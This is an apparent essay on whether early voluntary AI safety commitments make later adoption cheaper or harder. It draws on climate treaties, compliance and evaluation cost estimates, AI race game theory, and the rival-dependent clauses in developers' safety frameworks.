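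The players in this game knew exactly where the dangerous threshold was. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews earlier experiments and reports that groups can usually stay on the safe side of a known threshold, but that coordination collapses when the threshold's position is uncertain. Uncertainty is the more realistic assumption for the climate.

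### Other explanations of climate cooperation

Barrett and Dannenberg use their tipping experiment to interpret the history of environmental treaties. For more than fifty years governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. In the 1970s they switched to a technical standard under the MARPOL treaty, which required tankers to keep oil separate from ballast water. This was more expensive than limiting discharges but easier to enforce, because ports could turn away tankers that did not comply. Once enough ports did so, an owner with an old tanker had few places to sail. Virtually all tankers now meet the standard.

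The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, set national limits on greenhouse gases but had no effective way to enforce them. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and Japan declined to take part in its second phase.

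On this reading, participation spreads when a treaty changes the incentives so that each party wants to do what most others are doing. Early action matters because it helps bring this about, but someone has to design the rule that makes joining worthwhile. Three treaties are a small sample, and they differ in much besides their design. For example, replacing a family of chemicals is far easier than replacing fossil fuels.

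Early action can even discourage others. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes a hold-up problem in climate negotiations. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so in the next round it may have to accept a tighter limit than countries that invested less. Countries that expect this will invest less beforehand. Longer agreements reduce the problem by giving countries time to invest after settling the limits. This result is theoretical, and Harstad notes that Kyoto and Paris provide only two observations of global climate agreements.

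Other political scientists consider free-riding secondary for a different reason. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), whom Melnick cites as part of a growing literature, argue that conflict within countries over who gains and who pays explains climate policy better than free-riding does. For example, a coal-mining region may block a carbon tax no matter how many foreign governments have adopted one, and a government with a strong solar industry may act even if no other government has.

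Domestic conflict could also produce Melnick's correlations. If cheaper panels strengthen solar companies in many countries at once, those countries will pass laws at about the same time without learning from each other's policies. A catalytic effect is still possible, since foreign subsidies helped make the panels cheap, but it would work by changing which side wins at home. Melnick replies that domestic conflict does not rule out free-riding on other countries. A government may weigh its coal miners against its solar firms and still do less because it expects others to do more.

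### The record of the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, countries renew their pledges every five years, and each new pledge is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. For the 2025 round, the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* counted only 60 parties that had submitted or announced 2035 targets by the end of September, more than seven months after the deadline. It estimated that warming this century would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully delivered all their pledges, and about 2.8°C under existing policies. The agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C. In January 2026, the United States left the agreement for the second time.

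The goal is thus more ambitious than the pledges, and the pledges are more ambitious than the policies. Targets, pledges and contributions fell in the same order in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The agreement may still have made a difference, since nobody can observe what emissions would have been without it. Countries also state their pledges in such different terms that it is hard to tell who is making the larger sacrifice. Melnick cites Rowan (2025), which finds a positive relationship between countries' Paris targets and later pledges. This is consistent with a catalytic effect, but pledging is easier than enacting policies, and the gap between pledges and policies remains wide.

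### Cheaper turbines and the cost of restraint

The wind case is good evidence that early spending can help cut the price of a product that others want to buy. A power company that buys a cheap turbine gets electricity to sell, whether or not it cares about the climate. Some AI safety measures, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, could become cheaper in a similar way. But delaying a profitable model means lost sales and progress, and mass production can't reduce those losses.

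In climate policy, the closest equivalent to such a delay is burning less fossil fuel, and early cuts can make it harder for other countries to follow. As Barrett and Dannenberg point out, when some countries use less fuel, its price drops, which encourages others to use more. Polluting industries may also move to countries without limits. Wind and solar power ease this problem because they let a country give up coal and still have electricity. A developer that holds back a dangerous model has a comparable substitute only if it can sell a safer model that earns about as much.

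## What early movers pay and gain, and what later adopters save

A developer that makes a serious safety commitment has to write a policy, build tests, find outside assessors, test and protect each new model, publish some of what it does, and sometimes hold a model back. An early mover can make some of these tasks much cheaper for the next developer, as early buyers of wind turbines lowered the price for later buyers, but it can do very little to reduce the cost of others.

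### Writing the policy

The written policy is the easiest part of a safety commitment to copy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI, including American state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine include the same four steps for developers: write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. A company writing its first framework today can start from these steps and read how its rivals have addressed them, whereas Anthropic had no such model in 2023.

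There is little direct evidence on how much this saves, but estimates of compliance costs show how much there is to save. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what developers of general-purpose models would spend to comply with a strict draft of the EU's AI Act. The group wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to favor a low estimate, though it says its assumptions were cautious. The two models below took 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations to train, a hundredfold difference.

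| Cost per model | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra testing by the developer's own staff | €363,000 | €644,000 |
| Testing by outsiders | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Investment needed to build the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

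Documentation and quality management are the parts a follower could most easily copy. They make up 44% of the cost for the smaller model but only 25% for the larger one. The saving would be smaller than these shares, because a quality management system is a set of procedures for checking and approving products. A company can copy another's written procedures, but it still has to train its own staff to follow them.

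These figures are assumptions about salaries and fees, and they leave out the cost of delaying a model's release. Other estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one that puts compliance with the AI Act at up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system.

Analysts disagree partly because they count different costs. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the policy analyst Ben Mueller says his estimate includes a quality management system. European Commission staff left it out, saying most companies making AI systems already had one. The Future Society puts the cost of such a system at about €330,000, so this choice alone could explain most of a €400,000 estimate. The choice also matters for the catalytic model, because a medical device maker may find AI rules cheap to follow after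 years of following device rules. In that case, other companies' earlier AI commitments have saved it nothing.

The official cost estimates for California's privacy rules on automated decisions, reviewed in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.*, raise a similar problem. The state's economists expected each business to spend between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year, and 15% to 30% of that in later years. But these savings would come from a business's own experience, so even the first to comply would get them.

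The same review covers a rule proposed under President Biden that would have required developers of advanced models to report quarterly. Officials expected compliance to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. Three industry associations objected that the estimate was far too low. They had an interest in saying so, but the review also describes an audit that found some official paperwork estimates were far too high and others far too low.

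Governments that adopt AI rules later still have to pay to enforce them. California's Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) analysed a draft of SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI developers. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, with eight staff to handle incident reports, investigations and enforcement. Another state that copied California's text would spend little on drafting, but it would still need investigators. The committee did not estimate what developers would pay.

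### Building the tests

The clearest saving for later adopters comes from shared test software. In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect, a toolkit anyone can use. Inspect handles the routine work of an evaluation, such as giving a model a multi-step task, scoring the result and recording what happened. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests.

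According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo said Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes, where an AI agent can run code without reaching anything outside. METR, the evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. The institute has since published a guide to the rest of its testing infrastructure.

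Inspect also improves as more people use it, which is what Hale means by increasing returns. More than 240 people have contributed to its main code, so a developer that adopts it now gets a better tool than Apollo did.

The evidence comes from the institute itself and from satisfied users, and nobody in these accounts estimates the saving in money. The named beneficiaries are specialist evaluators rather than developers deciding whether to make a safety commitment. Still, months of engineering are a substantial saving for any small team. The British government paid for the original work and lost no customers by giving it away, whereas a company would have to consider whether giving away the same tool might help a rival.

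A developer still has to decide what to test for. The ready-made collection mainly covers general abilities such as coding and reasoning, and a company cannot tell from a good coding score whether its model could help somebody make a weapon.

### Testing each new model

A developer can copy another company's test, but it still has to pay to run that test on each new model of its own, because the other company's results are for a different model.

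*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects evaluation prices up to April 2026. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once through nine sets of tasks. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a reliable result requires repeated runs. Eight runs would cost about $320,000, or some $36,000 per model. The cost per model is less than 0.1% of the $50 million to $100 million that the article gives for training a frontier model, so a leading developer can easily afford it, though a university often cannot.

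Better models are more expensive to test. In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute reports how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) AI agents needed to complete hacking and programming tasks. Agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week.

A tester that keeps to an old token budget will therefore underestimate new models. The institute estimated that the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that take 14 hours when given 50 million. A later adopter that copied the smaller budget would save money but might miss the danger it was testing for.

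The total cost need not rise twentyfold when the budget does, because tokens tend to become cheaper and newer models solve some tasks with fewer of them. Researchers have also published ways to shorten older, fixed-question tests so that they rank models in nearly the same order for 1/200 to 1/100 of the cost. For tests of agents, the largest cost reduction so far is by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But a safety policy needs more than a ranking, because a model that ranks as less dangerous than others may still be too dangerous to release.

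The article on test prices recommends publishing full results so that others don't have to repeat the tests. This would help an auditor or a journalist checking a model that somebody else has already tested. It would help the next developer much less, because nobody has yet tested that developer's model.

### Finding an assessor

Earlier adopters can make assessors harder to find. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month. The promises are voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Six wealthy technology companies are now all looking for the same scarce experts, so a smaller company that wants an audit in January may have to wait or pay more.

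Over several years the effect could be the opposite, because steady demand gives accountants, security firms and evaluators a reason to train more people. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the draft of California's SB 53 postponed compulsory audits until 2030 so that the young AI auditing industry could grow. The legislature later dropped the requirement, and according to CSIS, developers now need only disclose whether they used an outside assessor. Illinois has since approved a law that requires outside evaluation.

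A lower price may also mean a worse audit. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for rules on auditors under the White House agreement, partly to keep those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who do not. The auditor has a commercial interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable, because a client may prefer an auditor who is cheap and asks few questions.

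BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what the British certification company plans to charge for assessments under the EU's AI Act, although BSI was still waiting for the official designation it needs to do them. It would charge €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system and €4,356 a day to assess technical documentation, datasets and models. A company with one site that needed five days of each would pay about €40,000, including the application fee, and then at least €2,720 a year.

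When BSI decides how many days an assessment needs, it considers, among other things, whether the client already holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. A certified client may need fewer days, but it has already paid for the certificate. Earlier clients would reduce the cost for later ones only if BSI's staff learned to work faster and BSI billed fewer days as a result.

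### Safeguards, disclosure and delay

Safeguards use resources that a developer could otherwise put into products. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but the team later got only 1% to 2%, according to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026). Making the promise took almost no resources, but keeping it would have taken a large amount of computing power away from other work, even if a rival had made the same promise first.

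Safety research can spread more easily. Once a company publishes a better way to stop a model from helping criminals, every other developer can use it. But Arbel points out that the inventor pays for the method while competitors copy it for free, so sharing can discourage early movers, as it did in Bosetti and colleagues' experiment.

Publishing a safety framework takes little staff time, but it can create legal risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The first companies to be investigated will help settle this at their own expense. Companies that publish later can learn from these cases, but they may learn to write vaguer promises, so their frameworks would be cheaper to adopt partly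 because they promise less.

A $1 million fine is also small for these companies. SB 53 counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so one fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Delay is probably the cost that early movers can do least to reduce for later adopters. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. Another developer with a similar model could study how Anthropic chose the first users and what went wrong, but it would still lose sales if it restricted its own release. Early movers can shorten delays caused by slow testing, because better tools and more assessors speed up the work, but they can do little when a model is too dangerous to sell.

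### A ledger for two developers

Suppose the first developer to adopt a safety policy spends 10 designing it and 4 testing its model, and loses 6 by releasing the model later than it could have. A second developer spends 2 adapting the first developer's design, but its testing and delay cost the same as the first developer's.

The third column below shows what happens if the second developer is working on a stronger model, for which testing and delay both cost twice as much. The last column shows what that developer would have paid if nobody had gone first.

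| | First mover | Follower, similar model | Follower, stronger model | Stronger model, nobody to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Testing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Delay | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 22 | 30 |

The follower with the stronger model pays 22, more than the first mover did, even though it got the design at almost no cost. The first mover still has a catalytic effect, because the follower would have paid 30 on its own. The saving is 8 in both cases, but it falls from 40% to 27% of what the follower would have paid alone.

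The follower's decision depends on what it gets in return. If it values the private benefit and the extra safety from its own contribution at 15 in total, it will adopt the policy when the cost is 12 and refuse when it is 22. At 22, the inducement cost is 7 (22 minus 15). Free test software that halved the cost of testing would reduce this to 3, and somebody would still have to cover the remaining 3 or shorten the delay.

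More generally, suppose that testing and delay cost the follower *m* times as much as they cost the first mover. The follower then pays 2 + 10*m* in total, compared with 20 for the first mover, so it pays more whenever *m* is greater than 1.8. The Future Society estimates that the developer's own testing takes 3 months for the smaller model and 5.3 months for the larger one, or 1.78 times as long. That ratio is an assumption, and real models differ in many ways besides size, but it suggests that a doubling of these costs is plausible.

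The follower's percentage saving also shrinks over time, even if models never get more expensive to test, because a developer designs its policy once but tests every model. If both developers in the example release five models and pay 10 for testing and delay each time, the first mover pays 60 in total and the follower 52, a saving of only 13%.

Hale's model requires the cost *c* to fall as participation grows. The cost of design does fall, but the costs of testing and delay may rise because AI models improve while companies are joining.

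### What early movers gain

Premise 1 requires some companies to have reasons of their own to go first. Anthropic went first, so at least one company thought it worthwhile. It is harder to say which benefit mattered, or whether any would make up for a long delay.

Early movers may gain customers' trust. Arbel compares two car makers. In 1956, Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 and promoted them heavily, but gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Three years later, Volvo introduced the three-point belt and let its competitors use the design. Volvo became one of the best-known car brands in the world, with a reputation centred on safety. Two companies are too few to show whether safety sells. Askell and colleagues also argue that customers can seldom tell how safe an AI model is, whereas a driver can at least see a seat belt.

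Business customers may be better informed. A bank that builds a service on another company's model can read that company's safety framework to find out what risks it might inherit, and investors can read it too. This helps an early mover only if customers or investors act on what they read, for example if customers pay more for a safer model.

Governments could reward early movers through their purchases. Arbel proposes giving companies that lead on safety priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. But a powerful customer can also punish companies for commitments it dislikes. Arbel cites the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as an example of how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer.

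Courts may provide a stronger incentive. In a negligence case, a court often looks at what similar companies do to decide what counts as reasonable care. Wildeford concludes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a voluntary practice can become a legal standard once experts support it and enough companies follow it. A developer that skips a common test would then find it harder to defend itself after an accident. The argument rests on general principles of negligence law, since courts have rarely had the chance to apply them to frontier AI.

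A reputation for safety could also help with hiring. Arbel notes that AI companies compete fiercely for researchers and expects some researchers to prefer employers with a strong safety record. This is plausible, but Arbel gives no figures for how many researchers such a record attracts or how much it saves a company in salaries.

Finally, an early mover may influence the law, and a company that already does what a new law requires will spend little to comply. Anthropic published its transparency proposal as a recommendation to legislators while American states were debating their bills. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing company practice became law. California's governor had earlier vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The resemblance between the new laws and company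 practice does not prove that publishing a policy early gave any company influence, since legislators may have responded to lobbying or to the risk of another veto.

These benefits change differently as more companies join, so an early mover's success is a poor guide to what its followers will gain. The legal risk of staying out should grow, because a practice is better evidence of reasonable care when nine developers follow it than when only one does. The catalytic model needs benefits that rise in this way. The marketing advantage may shrink, since a company cannot stand out by doing what everyone else does. Influence over the law is also worth most to those who act early, because there is less left to influence once the law has passed.

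### What early movers risk

An early mover can become a target of government action. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, the White House considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release, but in June 2026 it settled on a voluntary scheme. That month, the government issued an export control directive that barred people without US citizenship from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. CSIS links the administration's growing concern to the restricted release of Mythos.

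The government may have reacted to what Anthropic's models could do rather than to the company's caution. In that case, any developer with an equally capable model would have faced the same treatment. Even so, if rivals think that announcing a danger brings restrictions, they have a reason to say less about their own models.

Early movers also risk embarrassment if they later withdraw a commitment, though the consequences are often mild. In 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a more complicated geopolitical situation. Wildeford observes that companies can abandon voluntary commitments at any time with minimal immediate consequences, unless governments and the public hold them accountable.

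Going first is less risky when a company can easily drop its commitments, so this probably encourages some companies to make promises they would otherwise avoid. But those promises are less useful to everyone else. A rival that sees a new safety policy cannot tell whether the company will keep it once it becomes burdensome, so the rival learns little about whether such a policy is sustainable.

### Costs that early action raises

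Early action can also make things harder for later adopters, especially small ones. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. In The Future Society's estimates, the smaller model's developer spends about 19 times as large a share of its investment on compliance as the larger model's developer. Both shares are low, but a company with less money than OpenAI could struggle to survive a second round of outside testing or a three-month delay.

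A large company may therefore welcome a rule that it can afford and its smaller rivals cannot. If the company adopts an expensive practice first and then persuades a government to require that practice of everyone, it raises the cost of entering the market. The state laws passed so far show little sign of this, since CSIS describes them as modest and close to what large developers already do.

Legislators have also tried to protect small companies. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). BSI plans discounts of 10% for medium-sized clients, 15% for small ones and 20% for the smallest. The revenue threshold protects small companies better than the discounts do, because a small company that saves 15% of its assessor's fee still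 pays the full cost of preparing for the visit. But because the threshold depends on revenue rather than danger, a developer with revenue of $400 million escapes the heavier duties even if its model is as capable as those of its larger rivals.

Small evaluators face a similar problem, and no revenue threshold protects them. One run of PaperBench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research, costs about $9,500, so testing the same agent eight times would cost more than $75,000. OpenAI, which created PaperBench, also made a simpler version that costs less than half as much because many groups could not afford the full one. If early movers make such tests the accepted standard, later developers may depend on a few wealthy organisations to run them.

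Differences between laws raise costs even for large companies. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 and the EU's code of practice set deadlines that vary with severity. Illinois, unlike California, requires outside evaluation. The EU's rules apply to smaller models than the state laws do, and they also cover risks the states leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A developer that has prepared for California can reuse much of its work elsewhere, but it needs lawyers and staff to track every difference.

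A later adopter can avoid this by copying an early mover closely. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies, reports that New York changed its law to match California's more closely, which could make it easier to comply with both. New York replaced its computing-power definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. In the process, it narrowed the group of companies with additional duties and reduced the penalties. The rules became cheaper for developers to follow partly because New York weakened its own.

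## The gain from staying out while others restrain themselves

When a developer slows down for safety, its rivals can win some of its customers, staff and investors. As more developers slow down, a holdout has more to win, so early restraint can mean that every developer still outside gives up more by joining. Premise 3 fails if the gain from staying out exceeds what earlier adopters save their followers.

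In the example of ten developers, an added gain of 0.3 from staying out stopped the chain after one adopter. The second developer was left with a net cost of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so somebody could pay it 0.2 to join. But the third developer would then need 0.4, the fourth 0.6, and so on up to 1.8 for the tenth, and the nine payments would total 9.

Some payments would also have to continue after everyone had joined. If the measure costs money every year, the developer that started at 9 saves 9.9 thanks to the others but gives up a competitive gain of 2.7, which leaves it 1.8 short. It therefore leaves when the payments end, and so does the developer that started at 8. The other eight stay as long as the tools of those who left remain available. If each departure also removes the saving of 1.1 that the developer provided to the others, the rest leave one by one until only the first adopter remains.

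The 0.3 is invented, but common assumptions about AI markets also produce a gain that grows as more developers restrain themselves. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) assumes that teams share a fixed market in proportion to how fast they develop. Suppose ten developers share a market this way, and skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the other nine all skip it, a developer gets 10% of the market by skipping it too and 6.9% by being careful, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. If the other nine are all careful, it gets 14.3% by skipping the work and 10% by being careful, a difference of 4.3 points, which is more than a third larger.

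Some arguments for racing give no reason to think that early restraint makes joining harder for others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses alone falls behind, so both race. But an extra unit of capability adds the same amount of security whatever the opponent does, so the opponent's restraint makes a country more secure without making racing more tempting.

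### Why small groups cooperate more easily

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models whether AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. In the model, 100 people work in groups of *N*, such as laboratories or university departments. Each person has an endowment of 1 and either cooperates, by following the guideline at a cost of *c*, or defects. A group succeeds if the share of its members who cooperate reaches a threshold, *p*\*. If it fails, everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of their endowment with probability *r*. Both *r* and *m* describe the perceived danger, which may differ from the real danger.

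| Average payoff | Group succeeds | Group fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 − *c* | 1 − *rm* − *c* |
| Defector | 1 | 1 − *rm* |

In both columns the defector is better off by *c*. Cooperating pays only if it turns a failure into a success.

Suppose that *c* is 0.1, *r* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.6, so that each member loses 0.3 on average if the group fails. In a group of four that needs two cooperators, a member's choice decides the outcome when exactly one other member cooperates. The member then gets 0.9 by cooperating and an average of 0.7 by defecting, so it gains 0.2 by cooperating. Otherwise its choice doesn't affect the outcome, and it loses 0.1 by cooperating. Cooperating therefore gives a higher average payoff only if the chance of being decisive is above one third (*c* divided by *rm*).

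The chance that one member's choice is decisive shrinks as groups grow. A person working alone is always decisive. If groups form at random and half the members must cooperate, the chance can reach 44% in a group of four, but it never exceeds 26% in a group of ten or 18% in a group of twenty. With these costs, nobody in a group of ten would gain by cooperating, no matter how many people in the wider population cooperated.

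Even in groups of four, a member's chance of being decisive is above one third only while roughly 16% to 55% of the population cooperates. Below 16%, a member can rarely find a partner. Above 55%, the group usually succeeds without that member's cooperation. Cooperation would therefore need a push to get past 16%, then spread by itself until it stalled at around 55%. So participation can pass a tipping point, as Hale expects, and still stop well short of everyone because of free-riding.

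The people in the model do not calculate any of this. They imitate. At each step the model picks two people at random, and the first copies the second's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(λ(π₁ − π₂)))

where π₁ and π₂ are the payoffs of the first and second person's strategies, and λ, which LaCroix and Mohseni set at 5, determines how strongly payoffs matter. If the second person's strategy earns 0.1 more, the first copies it 62% of the time. If both earn the same, the probability is 50%. People also occasionally switch at random.

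In the simulations, cooperation did better when it required only a small sacrifice, when groups were small and when the product of *r* and *m* was high. It also generally did better when success required fewer cooperators. A small sacrifice did not guarantee success, and nearly universal cooperation was rare. More often, the population either mostly defected or could settle into a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Because only the product of *r* and *m* matters, simulated players respond the same way to an unlikely large loss and a likely small one if the average loss is the same.

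LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend separate agreements among laboratories or professional bodies, whose success others can imitate, rather than one universal set of principles. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, finds a similar argument against large groups in Schelling's work. Hale's argument for larger groups depends on differences between actors, but the people in LaCroix and Mohseni's model all face the same costs and risks.

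Small groups are a poor remedy for catastrophic risk. In the model, a group that succeeds is safe whatever other groups do. That can be true of harms like the mishandling of personal data, which a laboratory can prevent among its own staff, but a laboratory cannot protect itself from an epidemic that another laboratory's model helped to start. For such risks, the relevant group is everyone with a sufficiently dangerous model, and splitting it into smaller groups does not reduce the number who must cooperate.

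The model also assumes that a defector's advantage is *c* no matter how many others cooperate. It therefore covers free-riding but not a competitive gain that grows as rivals restrain themselves. If the model included such a gain, cooperation in the example would stall below 55%.

### Two firms that could both slow down

A holdout may also have to live with the disaster it risks. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms can choose any speed of development between 0 and 1 at any moment. Safety, meaning alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed slower speed, *g*. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. Firm *i*'s profit is

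e^(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ)

where *A*ᵢ is its own capability, *A*ⱼ is its rival's, and α is larger than β. When the rival slows down, each further advance brings firm *i* a larger increase in profit, just as the objection assumes. But firm *i* then also has more profit to lose in a disaster.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as it is in the model. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pausing together. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing, in which the firms hold their capabilities to what safety allows, is an equilibrium and racing forever is not. Between these values, both pacing and racing forever are equilibria. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the two values are 0.5 and 1.

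In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down until the other firm catches up, and both then keep pace with safety, they are better off than if they race. But if the follower races whatever happens, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 by racing straight away. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race. The leader therefore gains from restraint only if it expects the follower to join in.

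Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, so an early mover might have a catalytic effect by publishing research that speeds up safety progress for both firms. However, the model takes *g* as given, so it does not show whether a firm would fund that research. Fast safety progress also does not guarantee restraint, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

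Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can see each other's progress only once a model comes out, because one firm can race undetected until then. With *g* at one half and a year's delay before detection, that firm gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed development. In much of the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough.

### Pledges with a penalty attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* examines whether promises between rivals can keep them from racing. In its model, teams meet in pairs over many rounds and imitate strategies that do well. Some always take safety precautions and others never do. Skipping precautions makes a team *s* times as fast, but with probability *p*ᵣ a disaster wipes out its gains.

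If *s* is 1.5, teams learn to take precautions by themselves when this risk is above 78%, or 1 − 1/(3*s*). Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off taking precautions but learn to skip them. Below 33%, or 1 − 1/*s*, skipping precautions is better even for the group, because the extra speed outweighs the expected losses. A law requiring precautions everywhere would therefore do harm in this range.

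In the model, two teams can then promise each other to take precautions and agree on a penalty for breaking that promise. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which reviews this work, reports that such pledges lead to high levels of whatever behaviour is best for the group, at every level of risk.

This is encouraging for voluntary commitments, but most AI companies' commitments lack the penalty. A rival cannot fine a developer for abandoning its safety framework, and SB 53 provides for fines only in California. The model also puts the risk on the team that skips precautions. When other people bear much of the harm, the total risk must be higher before a selfish team will take precautions voluntarily.

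### When staying out gains little

Some safety measures also make a product better. An AI agent that avoids accidentally deleting a customer's files is both safer and easier to sell, so a developer gains nothing by skipping the work that prevents such mistakes. But companies would probably do this work even without an early mover to follow. This argument also does not apply to measures that customers dislike, such as a long delay or a refusal to answer certain questions about biology.

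A developer that is far behind may also gain little from its rivals' restraint. If it is a year behind the leader and the leader pauses for three months, it is still nine months behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for a developer in this position, since in its cooperative equilibrium the follower races until it catches up.

People who fall behind may not behave so harmlessly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything, including the prize. The game lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe development attracted players when it offered a chance to catch up. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly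 predict their later choices once the analysis accounted for their position in the race and what had happened so far.

The finding comes from exploratory analyses, and the game is too short for anyone to fall years behind. The finding therefore applies better to close rivals than to distant ones, and close rivals also have the most to gain from another developer's pause. A developer too far behind to pose a commercial threat can still cause a catastrophe once its model becomes capable enough.

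The remaining reply is that a holdout may itself fear the harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be and uncertainty about the technology. The paper argues that self-interest could lead states to accept a moratorium. It also cites writers who consider the race a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does.

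Early restraint is more useful in a trust dilemma, because it can help convince the other side that restraint is mutual. But whether a state or company is in a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. A government that takes the risk seriously may pause if a rival does, while one that thinks the danger is exaggerated will see a chance to get ahead.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

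OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. The "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers cases where another developer releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, subject to three conditions. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

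The clause has some logic, although it attracted criticism (Fortune, 2025). If criminals can already get help from a rival's model, safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. In Hale's notation, the rival's carelessness reduces Δ, the benefit of OpenAI's own contribution. This is a catalytic effect in reverse, in which one company's failure to act weakens another's reason to act.

The conditions limit the damage but do not remove it. The more dangerous the rival's release, the easier it is to argue that weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add little to the overall risk. And if every developer had such a clause, a single careless company could allow all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own. Even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its internal safety advisers consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when they judge whether safeguards are good enough.

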